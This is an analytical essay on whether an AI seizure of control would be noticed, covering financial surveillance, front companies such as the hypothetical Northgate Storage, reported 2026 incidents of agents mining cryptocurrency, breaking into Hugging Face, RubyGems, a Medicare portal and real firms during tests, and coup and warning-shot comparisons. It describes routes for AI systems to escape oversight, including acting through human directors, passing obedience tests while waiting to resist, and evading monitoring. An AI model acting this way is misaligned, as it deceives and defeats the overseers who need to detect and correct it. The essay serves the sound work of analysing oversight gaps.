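People investigating a site for one reason can still discover something else. The Southern Environmental Law Center found the extra turbines at Colossus because it was concerned about air pollution. An inspector checking a site's noise might notice that it had no customers. But a hidden project could avoid most such visits by keeping the noise down, paying its water bills and filling in the survey.

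## Would the money leave a trail?

A hidden project needs money even if it makes little noise and pays its water bills, so a defender of the objection can point to bank accounts instead of buildings. An AI system gathering resources would have to receive and spend large sums, and governments already require banks to look out for unusual payments. Criminals face the same scrutiny, so how often they are caught gives a rough idea of how well it would work against an AI.

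### Who watches the money

Before a bank opens an account, it has to find out who the customer is. As ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* explains, in these "know your customer" checks the bank inspects a passport, then uses a selfie or a live test to confirm that its holder is real and present. A company usually has to name its directors and main owners. The bank must keep monitoring the account for payments that seem unusual for that customer.

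If something looks wrong, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to a government agency. American banks generally have 30 days to file it after they notice the activity, or 60 if they can't name a suspect. A report doesn't freeze the account. Investigators receive so many reports that they have to choose which to pursue.

Cryptocurrency can bypass banks, but most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. The ledger lists addresses instead of names, so analysts work out which addresses probably belong to the same owner and follow the money until it reaches an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually has to identify its customers. Under the Travel Rule, exchanges must also pass on the names of sender and recipient. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering,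 found that 83 per cent of the jurisdictions it surveyed had put this rule into law, up from 73 per cent in 2025 (FATF, 2026). Many had yet to enforce it effectively.

Owners can also avoid exchanges by keeping their coins in "self-hosted" wallets that they control themselves. According to 21 Analytics, a compliance company, transfers between such wallets remain visible on the blockchain but usually involve no business that must check customers or report suspicions. In FATF's 2026 survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated these transfers high risk.

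A cloud company that rents out AI chips knows who pays and how much computing each customer uses. But its billing department mainly checks that bills are paid and watches for stolen cards and hacked accounts, so it has little reason to question a customer who rents a thousand chips and pays on time.

### How much criminal money gets stopped

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 per cent of world output. Authorities were seizing or freezing less than 1 per cent of illicit flows, according to the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011). OCCRP's *Criminals May Have Laundered Almost 3% of Global GDP* (2011) puts the share at about 0.2 per cent for the proceeds of drug trafficking and other transnational organised crime.

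These figures are old, and RUSI's *Igniting Global Asset Recovery* calls the estimate of less than 1 per cent outdated. Newer sources give no precise replacement, but they don't suggest much improvement. FATF (2025) rated more than 80 per cent of jurisdictions as low or moderate in their effectiveness at recovering criminal assets. Nasdaq Verafin's *2026 Global Financial Crime Report* (2026) put illicit flows at $4.4 trillion, up $1.3 trillion since 2023. The company sells software that detects financial crime, so it has an interest in high estimates. Its method also differs from UNODC's.

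The share of money seized understates how much investigators detect, because they may find an account in a country that won't cooperate or trace a payment after the recipient has spent it. They can also be very good at following money when they try. In one American case, blockchain analysis helped them trace more than $400 million, and the court accepted the analysis as reliable evidence. In another, a fund of confiscated assets helped more than 40,000 victims recover 91 per cent of their losses.

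Even if investigators could eventually reconstruct its payments, an AI system could still buy computing power if it spent the money first. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion for scam gangs and North Korean hackers between 2021 and 2025, an average of about $2.2 million a day.

### The Bybit theft

On about 21 February 2025, hackers stole roughly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, published 51 addresses linked to the stolen money, and asked exchanges and other businesses to block transactions with them (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). The thieves had already converted some of the money to Bitcoin and other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses. The FBI expected them to launder the rest and turn it into ordinary money.

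Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 4 per cent of the money was frozen and about 28 per cent had become untraceable. Investigators could still trace the remaining two-thirds but had not frozen it.

Investigators attributed the theft in five days, compared with a year or more for the attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Even at that speed, the response recovered very little. Attribution was fast partly because the FBI already had a name, "TraderTraitor", for this kind of North Korean operation and could compare the theft with earlier ones. Investigators would have no earlier AI thefts to compare with an AI system's first large one, and might well blame North Korea.

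Spending stolen money is harder than moving it. At the earlier rough estimate of $50,000 per chip for a complete data centre, $1.5 billion would pay for one with 30,000 chips, but a chip maker or construction firm would want to know where the buyer got the money. Thieves have to pay launderers to give the money a plausible source, which takes time and involves people who could talk.

### What an AI system would have to earn

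In 2024 Cotra's organisation, METR, published an analysis of rogue replication. In this scenario, copies of an AI system get out of their developer's control and earn money, for example by sending emails that trick companies into paying the wrong account. They spend the money on computing power to run more copies, which earn more. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening at scale, and thought that authorities would struggle to shut down copies spread across many small sites.

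Paying for things has become easier for AI agents since then. ITPro reports that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have completed thousands of purchases made by agents. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), cryptocurrency also offers agents a way into the economy, because agents can set up businesses, draft contracts and exchange funds.

The sums need not be large. At an assumed rate of roughly $2.50 an hour, renting one AI chip costs about $60 a day. The table compares the rent for clusters of different sizes with Nasdaq Verafin's estimate of illicit flows, which works out to about $12 billion a day.

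| Chips | Rent per day | Rent per year | Share of daily illicit flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6,000 | $2.2 million | 0.00005% |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $22 million | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | $600,000 | $219 million | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | $6 million | $2.2 billion | 0.05% |

The $2.2 million a day that passed through the Cambodian group would have rented about 36,000 chips around the clock for five years.

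The last column makes hiding look easier than it is. Banks check each account for payments that don't suit the customer, rather than searching a pool of $12 billion for a stray $60,000. Payments of $60,000 a day would stand out in a hairdresser's account, but in a software company's account they would look like an ordinary cloud bill.

Growth could also look ordinary. Suppose the copies on each chip earned $90 a day against the $60 rent, and the system used the surplus to rent more chips once a month. The number of chips would grow by half each month, from 10 to 1,000 in about eleven and a half months. The monthly bill would rise from $18,000 to $1.8 million, and many investors would take the operation for a promising start-up.

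Finding the customers would be the hard part. If anyone could rent equally capable AI systems openly, competition would push the $90 down towards $60, and the growth would stop. Fraud doesn't have that problem, but its victims complain. In June 2025 Spanish police broke up an investment fraud that had allegedly laundered about €460 million from more than 5,000 people.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

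An AI agent has already diverted computing power to make money without being asked. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

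The team at first suspected a badly configured network or an outside hacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had used some of the team's chips for mining and, in one instance, opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic. Its tasks required neither the mining nor the connection.

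This partly supports the objection. The firewall picked up the traffic, and the researchers found the cause even though their first explanation was wrong. But they were best placed to find it, because they owned the training records and had a reason to look at them. A bank would have had nothing to examine, since the agent was using chips that the team was already paying for. The mining also stood out because training servers aren't supposed to mine cryptocurrency. The same traffic from a cryptocurrency mining company would have been unremarkable.

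The public heard about the incident much later. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The account was publicly available in a section on training data for more than two months before Axios reported on it in March 2026.

There is no sign that ROME wanted the money for anything. The researchers describe the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. The case is therefore weak evidence about deliberate plans to gather resources, but it shows that an agent may try to make money without being told to.

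### When an agent makes the payment

The trail would be much easier to follow if banks had to identify every AI agent that moved money, but in late 2026 they were still working out how to do it. Gordon (2026) reports in *Know your agent* that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, warned that checking agents would be the next compliance challenge for financial firms. In September, Congress took up the issue, including who is responsible for an agent's payments (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, 2026).

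In mid-November, financial officials were still discussing how a bank can tell whether a customer's agent has the authority to move money, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) lists Visa and Kinexys, a J.P. Morgan business, among the companies piloting "know your agent" controls. Apparently no general rule yet required agents to identify themselves as agents. Existing rules require identification of the account holder, but an agent can use the account of a person who has passed every check.

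ITPro gives the example of an agent that buys software for a customer. The payment clears and nothing about it looks suspicious, but the seller doesn't know who authorised the agent, or whether it has started renewing licences that nobody approved.

In November 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that major American banks had been blocking outside agents from operating inside customers' accounts. Mayes announced no charges and didn't name the banks, so her investigation has revealed little so far about what the agents did.

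Blocking agents would make it harder for them to empty a customer's account, but it wouldn't stop the payments at Northgate Storage, where the agent works through human directors. A director would log in to the bank herself and make the payment because her investor had asked her to.

### Money with an honest explanation

The objection is right about large, fast transfers that nobody can explain. If $1.5 billion vanishes from an exchange, people notice within hours. If a new company with no customers receives $20 million from abroad, its bank will probably ask about it. An AI system that raised its money this way would have investigators after it before it had built much, even if they couldn't get the money back.

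Suppose instead that Northgate Storage sells AI bookkeeping to 400 small firms for $5,000 a month each. It takes in $2 million a month and spends $1.8 million of that renting 1,000 chips. The customers are real and happy with the work. Northgate files its accounts and pays its taxes, and its chip rental looks normal to the cloud company because AI businesses use a lot of computing power.

Rules against money laundering would be almost useless here because their main purpose is to find money that comes from crime. Drug traffickers have to disguise where their income came from, and they are most exposed while doing so. Northgate could skip that step because its invoices would be genuine.

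An AI's purchases would be more revealing than its income. Banks and suppliers check payments against sanctions lists, and some goods, such as weapons and certain chemicals, need a licence. A bookkeeping company that started ordering explosives would attract attention even if it had earned the money honestly. Spending on servers, land, lawyers and lobbyists would not attract the same attention, and an AI system that governments had already put in charge of their weapons would not need to order any.

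## Would anyone know that an AI was behind it?

Suppose Northgate's bank does ask about a payment. The director shows her passport and explains that her investor wanted the servers. Every answer is true as far as she knows, and the bank closes the query without learning who made the decision.

Attribution can fail in two ways. People may not know who acted, because an AI system worked through people, companies or accounts that look independent. Or they may know which system acted, because it openly belongs to a company or a ministry, but not know whether anyone was directing it. Better identity checks might expose an AI system hidden behind others, but they would not reveal whether a ministry's own system still followed the minister.

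### Companies with nobody in them

An AI system that controlled a company could use it to sign contracts, hold a bank account and own land without having any legal status of its own. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US law may already let software control a company that has no human owner. In his example, someone sets up a limited liability company with an operating agreement that commits it to follow the decisions of a piece of software. The founder then resigns, leaving the software in charge of a company with no owners. Under one widely used model law, such a company dissolves after 90 days without owners, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override that rule. Critics reply that legislators never meant to allow this and that a court would probably say so.

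Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the problem went well beyond Bayern's example. Algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, he wrote, and such a company could move if one government tightened its rules. Governments, especially in the United States, also don't know who controls the companies they register. He expected these entities to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. But crime attracts investigators, so an AI would be less likely to be noticed if its company did ordinary legal work such as bookkeeping.

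The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to close the gap in US records by requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there subject to the rule. The original rule could have exposed the AI behind Northgate only indirectly, because it covered individuals and an AI agent is not one. The directors could have listed themselves. If they had also listed their investor, they would have needed a name and an identity document for someone who did not exist, which might have made them suspicious.

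Northgate has human directors, so it does not need Bayern's arrangement. An AI system that can deceive or pay people can act through them more easily than through a company with nobody in it.

### The workers behind the laptops

North Korea has used borrowed identities to hide its role in remote work. Its government has sent thousands of IT workers abroad, mainly to China and Russia, to take remote jobs with Western companies under false names. Accomplices in the United States receive the laptops that employers send, so the workers appear to live there.

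Christina Chapman hosted such laptops at her home in Arizona from 2020 to 2023. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Managers at the companies gave their worker tasks, read his messages and paid him, but they were wrong about who he was. The money averages about $55,000 per company, which looks like ordinary pay for a contractor. $17 million would be enough to rent nearly 800 chips for a year at the $60 a day per chip assumed earlier.

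In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 caught one of these workers almost immediately. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, but his new computer began loading malware as soon as he received it. If he had simply done the job, he would probably have lasted much longer.

Some of this would be easier for an AI system, which could hold many jobs at once and generate a face and voice for the interviews. It would still need people to receive the laptops, and they are the scheme's weak point. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop sites in 16 states. But the FBI was looking for North Koreans, whom it had been warning employers about since 2022. Investigators who found an AI system's accomplices might assume that they also worked for Pyongyang. As with the chip smugglers, the court cases include only schemes that failed.

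### How long attribution took in 2026

Before 2026 there was little direct evidence about how quickly people could trace an action to an AI system. Since then, several AI companies have found that agents they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

The quickest attribution to an AI followed an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into part of its systems between 11 and 13 July while trying to solve a security test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had run the whole intrusion. Its staff had used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. But they did not know which model was involved, and they believed a criminal was running it after either bypassing a commercial model's safeguards or downloading a model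 that had none. They reported the attack to the police.

OpenAI did not suspect itself either. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried that the intruder might have reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on their own research systems, which they did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its break-in, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

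Attribution took nine days from the first break-in, but it involved some luck. The activity that set off OpenAI's alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have looked at the agents' files for some time, and Hugging Face might have kept looking for a human criminal.

The table compares this case with four others, counting from the day or month when each began.

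| Incident | Who noticed first | The mistake | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face, within five days | Staff suspected a criminal with an AI agent | 9 days | 10 days |
| Medicare statistics portal in Australia, 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | Government systems missed the breach | Within 54 days | 97 days |
| RubyGems, 11 May | RubyGems, within a day | Researchers could not explain the attack's purpose | Unclear | 123 days |
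| Anthropic's security tests, from April | Anthropic, in a later review | Models took real companies for part of a test | 12 to 16 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Google's security tests, May | Irregular, the testing firm | Gemini took a real company for a fictional one | Two to three months | About four months |

The Medicare case has the best-documented delays, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent broke into a statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The company took another 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff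 read the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The head of government's staff heard about the breach 92 days after it happened, and somebody already knew for about 40 per cent of that time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will also look at why the government's systems missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and ministers called the effect minor.

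The staff of RubyGems, a service where programmers share code written in Ruby, noticed an attack almost immediately, but nobody outside OpenAI is known to have traced it to its source in the first four months. AI agents began uploading hundreds of malicious packages on 11 May, and RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the packages collected information from British local government websites, which puzzled researchers because the information was already public.

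The purpose makes sense only if the culprit was an AI system with an office task. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents, which OpenAI had told to fill in spreadsheets and write reports, used RubyGems as a makeshift web browser. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or listed it as their author. Yet the label does not seem to have led anyone to OpenAI at the time, perhaps because a hacker could have typed it as a joke or to mislead investigators.

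Three researchers from a non-profit, the Nightingale Collective, published the attribution on 11 September, and OpenAI confirmed it. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Willison (2026) was most convinced by the researchers' comparison with a case from May, when OpenAI's agents took over a little-known German wiki and made more than 15,000 edits to it. The two groups of agents collected similar files in similar ways. A previously solved case also helped to solve the Bybit theft.

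The researchers understood that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison argued that, if so, OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records, even after Hugging Face, or knew and kept quiet, and he thought both possibilities were bad.

The remaining two rows of the table come from tests run with Irregular, a firm that several AI developers used to measure their models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on closed networks, but an error had left the networks connected to the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with the firm.

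According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three break-ins within two days. It had told Claude, its AI model, that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and Claude took the real companies it found for part of the exercise. In four runs, an older model recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer one noticed signs that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The most recent model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic blames the test set-up more than the models, a conclusion that suits it as their developer, but says that the lengths one of them went to "fall short of ideal behavior". It disclosed a fourth case in September.

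The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and that Irregular alerted Google in late July. The public learned of the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. Google said it had notified the companies and had seen no need for a public announcement, because Gemini did no harm and stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* gives Google's reasons in more detail. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

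These cases give the objection some support. People eventually traced each attack to a particular company's agents, and the most conspicuous one led to the discovery of quieter ones. Anthropic began its review because of the Hugging Face attack, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it also began after that attack. One conspicuous failure can make people search years of records, and the lags should shorten now that developers know what to look for.

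This is only partly reassuring, because the conspicuous attack came after most of the quiet ones. Of the five victims whose awareness is on record, only Hugging Face and RubyGems noticed anything, and both faced a flood of activity. The Australian government and the two companies that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July noticed nothing, and each of those cases involved only a handful of agents. A system that acted slowly and rarely would look more like the breaches that victims missed. The table also leaves out any incident that nobody has discovered.

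These agents were trying to get files, test answers or statistics, not to take power. The RubyGems agents used words like "hack" and "evil" in what they uploaded, but many agents at Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). It is worrying that even careless agents went unattributed for months, though few people were looking for rogue agents at the time.

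A system seeking control would have another advantage if it copied itself to servers rented under Northgate's name, because its original developer would have no transcripts of what it did there. Anthropic and OpenAI had transcripts to search because the agents had run on computers where the companies recorded what each agent did.

### Labels for agents

Some researchers want agents to carry a deliberate version of the "oai" label. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration number. Anyone dealing with the system could then look up information such as its record of incidents or whom to contact if it needs shutting down. Payment companies are testing "know your agent" controls, which apply a similar idea to purchases.

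If OpenAI's agents had carried such identifiers, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on the first day. But an agent that is already breaking rules has no reason to identify itself. Developers could instead have the network attach the identifier so that the agent could not remove it, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet by getting around their network's controls.

Websites could also refuse agents without identifiers, but agents could then pretend to be people. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues suggested "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. These would stop many automated accounts, but an agent could still pay an accomplice to get around them, as Chapman's laptops suggest. Northgate's directors would qualify for credentials without any deception, because they are real people.

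Identifiers would therefore work best for accidents, when an agent belongs to a company that is willing to be found. They would have shortened most of the lags in the table. With a hidden principal, they would mainly increase the number of people it needed to involve.

### When everyone knows which system it is

An authorised AI system does not need to hide its identity, because its owner deployed it and it acts in the owner's name. Anyone can find out whose it is, but outsiders cannot easily find out whether the owner still decides what it does.

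OpenAI's staff faced this problem before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on its research network, and staff correctly traced it to agents taking a security test. The agents were using a shared piece of software to leave one another messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after that software failed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

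The staff had known all along whose agents these were, but they misjudged how far the agents had strayed from what anyone had asked them to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The mistake is understandable, though, because the test required the agents to attack things. When a system's job involves behaviour that would look alarming elsewhere, its owner can easily mistake the first signs of something worse for the system doing its job well.

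The Medicare agent had an even more ordinary task. Its first contact with the portal seems to have been routine, and OpenAI's models had also visited three other Australian government sites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said those visits appeared "entirely normal" and that the models had reached only public information. But according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it broke into the Medicare portal. An official who knew whose agent it was would still not have known which visit to worry about.

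In a seizure of control, the authorised system might be running part of a government. For example, a benefits ministry might use an AI system to draft decisions for an official to sign. She signs 400 in one eight-hour day each week, which gives her 72 seconds for each, and she has not rejected one for a year. The ministry would expect the same record if the system were excellent, if she had stopped reading the drafts, or if the system had learned which drafts she would accept. An identity check would find nothing wrong, because each decision carries the ministry's letterhead and a genuine signature.

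The ministry could test her by planting mistakes in 20 drafts. If she caught 18, she would still be reading them, and if she caught two, the system would in effect be deciding. But even a careful official might miss a system that approved slightly too many claims from one region, because each draft would look reasonable on its own.

Testing the system itself is harder. The minister could order an unexpected change of policy and check whether the system's decisions followed it. A system that had simply drifted from its instructions might fail this test, but one waiting for a better moment to resist would pass, because obeying one order would barely set it back and would earn it more trust. The minister would learn whether it could refuse her only by giving an order that it was prepared to resist, and by then it might be too late to regain control.

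Outsiders also depend on the owner for evidence. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour independently. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, a period that includes the attack but not the 27 June decision to let the test continue. An owner also has an interest in whether the AI is found responsible. A company that has lost control of its system may prefer to say that it was in charge, to reassure customers and investors, while a government that ordered something shameful may prefer to say that its system acted alone.

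The law will often hold an AI system's owner responsible whether or not anyone was directing the system. This helps victims, who can seek compensation without proving what went on inside it, but a court may then never need to ask whether anyone was directing it. The owner may not want to ask either, because a hospital or ministry that found nobody was directing its system would have to consider switching it off, along with everything that had come to depend on it.

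## Would a seizure of control bring conflict or harm that people could see?

Some defenders of the objection think people would not need bank records or identity checks to detect a takeover, because the takeover itself would be visible. They argue that humans would resist, so an AI system could take control only by fighting a war that everyone would notice. They also expect weaker systems to try first and fail in public, which would warn everyone before a stronger one succeeded. Coups and civil wars provide some evidence about the first claim, and the AI incidents of 2026 provide some about the second.

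### From quiet to fighting

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people could stop it in time. He compares a takeover to civil wars and revolutions, in which people mostly avoid isolated attacks that would fail, then quickly start fighting once they see a chance to act together and win. He thinks AI systems with hidden aims would likewise do their work and wait, apart from scattered incidents too small to make the world give up AI.

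A reader of his essay noted that humans could also go from quiet to fighting. Civil wars divide people with competing interests, but an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so people would have good reason to unite. The reader did not insist on this, because humanity has often failed to coordinate on global problems. People would also have to agree that a takeover was under way before they could unite against it.

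Coups are a closer comparison than civil wars, because plotters usually turn existing institutions against the government instead of raising an army. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. In 227 of them, the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days, so governments that could see a coup happening lost about half the time.

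Coups mostly happen in countries with weak institutions, so that success rate is a poor guide to how likely a coup would be to succeed in the United States or France. Powell and Thyne also counted only open attempts, which leaves out plots that the police broke up early or that their members abandoned. The chance of success from the day a plot begins must therefore be well below half.

Their figures do not show how long plotters stay hidden, but individual cases give some idea. In Portugal, army captains began meeting in September 1973 over promotion rules, a dispute the government knew about. On 16 March 1974 one regiment marched on Lisbon too early and turned back, and the authorities arrested about 200 soldiers. Forty days later the captains' movement overthrew the government in a single day, with only a handful of deaths.

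President Allende of Chile had a similar warning. On 29 June 1973 a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in Santiago, and the head of the army, Carlos Prats, put down the revolt within hours. Prats resigned in August, and Allende replaced him with Augusto Pinochet, whom he believed to be loyal. A coup brought Pinochet to power 74 days after the failed revolt.

Both governments saw a failed attempt and still fell within three months. But a warning can also help defeat a coup within hours. On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, a Turkish officer told the intelligence agency about a coup planned for that night. The plotters moved the start forward to the evening, when the streets were still full, and by morning the coup had failed.

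The Turkish plot failed partly because it had to include people who might talk. A plot among copies of one AI model might include no one who would talk, although copies can give one another away by accident. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw its agents leaving messages for each other but let the test continue.

Fighting would reveal a seizure of control, but perhaps only on the day it happened. Whether that was soon enough for humans to respond would depend on how much force they still commanded.

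### The attempts that nobody sees

The claim that weaker systems would fail in public first has a different problem. People find clumsy attempts more often than skilled ones, so the attempts they know about are a biased sample. A long run of failures could therefore mean that the controls work, or that people have caught only the clumsy attempts.

Suppose that AI systems make 100 attempts in a year to get around their controls, of which 90 are clumsy and 10 are skilled. People find 90 per cent of the clumsy attempts and 10 per cent of the skilled ones, and stop every attempt they find. They will know of 81 clumsy attempts and one skilled one, and will have missed nine of each. Skilled attempts will make up about 1 per cent of the known cases but 10 per cent of all attempts.

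The next year, people find only 50 attempts. The table shows two ways this could happen with the same detection rates.

| Situation | Attempts | Skilled attempts | Found | Missed | Skilled attempts among those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 10 | 82 | 18 | 1 |
| Year 2, if the systems behave better | 61 | 6 | 50 | 11 | Fewer than 1 |
| Year 2, if the systems become more skilled | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 |

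In the second row, training has made the systems safer. In the third, they make as many attempts as before, but more than twice as many go undetected. An official who looked only at the number of known attempts would see the same improvement in both rows.

The last column offers a clue, since five skilled attempts among 50 is a bad sign even when the total has fallen. The clue would be weak with only a few real incidents. Developers could learn more by planting attempts and counting how many their monitors catch.

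A defender of the objection could reasonably reply that seizing control would probably take many skilled steps, not just getting around one control. Even with only a 10 per cent chance of noticing each step, people would probably notice at least one in a plan of 20. But they would see it out of context and might take it for just another incident.

Real systems show some signs of the problem in the third row. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than earlier models did. A system that can tell a test from real work may fail fewer tests without being any safer.

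Monitoring has gaps too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. There is no report that any agent did so, but such an attempt would be missing from the count.

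### The case against relying on a warning shot

A warning shot is a limited, visible AI failure that could prompt people to act before an irreversible one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so people could not learn from that failure and try again. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the book's online supplement, they write that a smaller failure might alarm people in time, but advise against counting on it.

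One reason they give is that the warnings are unlikely to be clear. By August 2025, AI systems had already lied to their developers, tried to escape from servers and attempted blackmail. In 2010, some people expected that any one of these would make the world take notice. But the systems did these things only some of the time, in contrived laboratory tests, and might have been playing a role. The damage an AI does also does not grow in proportion to its ability, so a system partway to superintelligence would not necessarily cause a smaller disaster that served as a warning.

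Repetition then makes each new sign less striking. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him, and most experts thought he was wrong. When someone raises an alarm too early and others reasonably dismiss it, the same alarm later sounds like something people have already dealt with. Each better escape attempt by an AI then draws less attention, until one succeeds and it is too late. Similarly, the investment boom has made new data centres unsurprising.

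They also think that a disaster large enough to alarm everyone would probably come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligent one would not make clumsy mistakes. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the danger came from bad people, and that the companies needed to move faster to build defences. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might say that a cleverer AI would have seen through the trick.

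Even an obvious shock might not lead to a sensible response. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts worried about research that makes viruses deadlier or easier to spread. The pandemic drew the world's attention to the danger, and scientists could not agree whether a laboratory leak had caused it. Yet in August 2025 this research was still going on in most of the world with few restrictions.

COVID is a limited example of inaction, because governments responded to the pandemic on an enormous scale, closing borders and paying for vaccines that were ready within a year. But they did little about one possible cause, which remained in dispute. This is still close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, that people will respond vigorously to the harm and leave its source alone.

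They contrast this with Apollo 1, whose crew of three died when their cabin caught fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to probable causes such as worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and later crews flew in a safer design. Developers cannot yet explain an AI system's behaviour in that detail. When a system misbehaves, they retrain it until the misbehaviour becomes rare.

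### Why some warnings might work

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a warning could help if people had prepared for it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had not carried them out, because some officials already wanted to remove its government. A minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials in several countries already wanted one. The example also suggests that a shock gives power to whichever side has a plan ready, even if the plan does not fit the shock.

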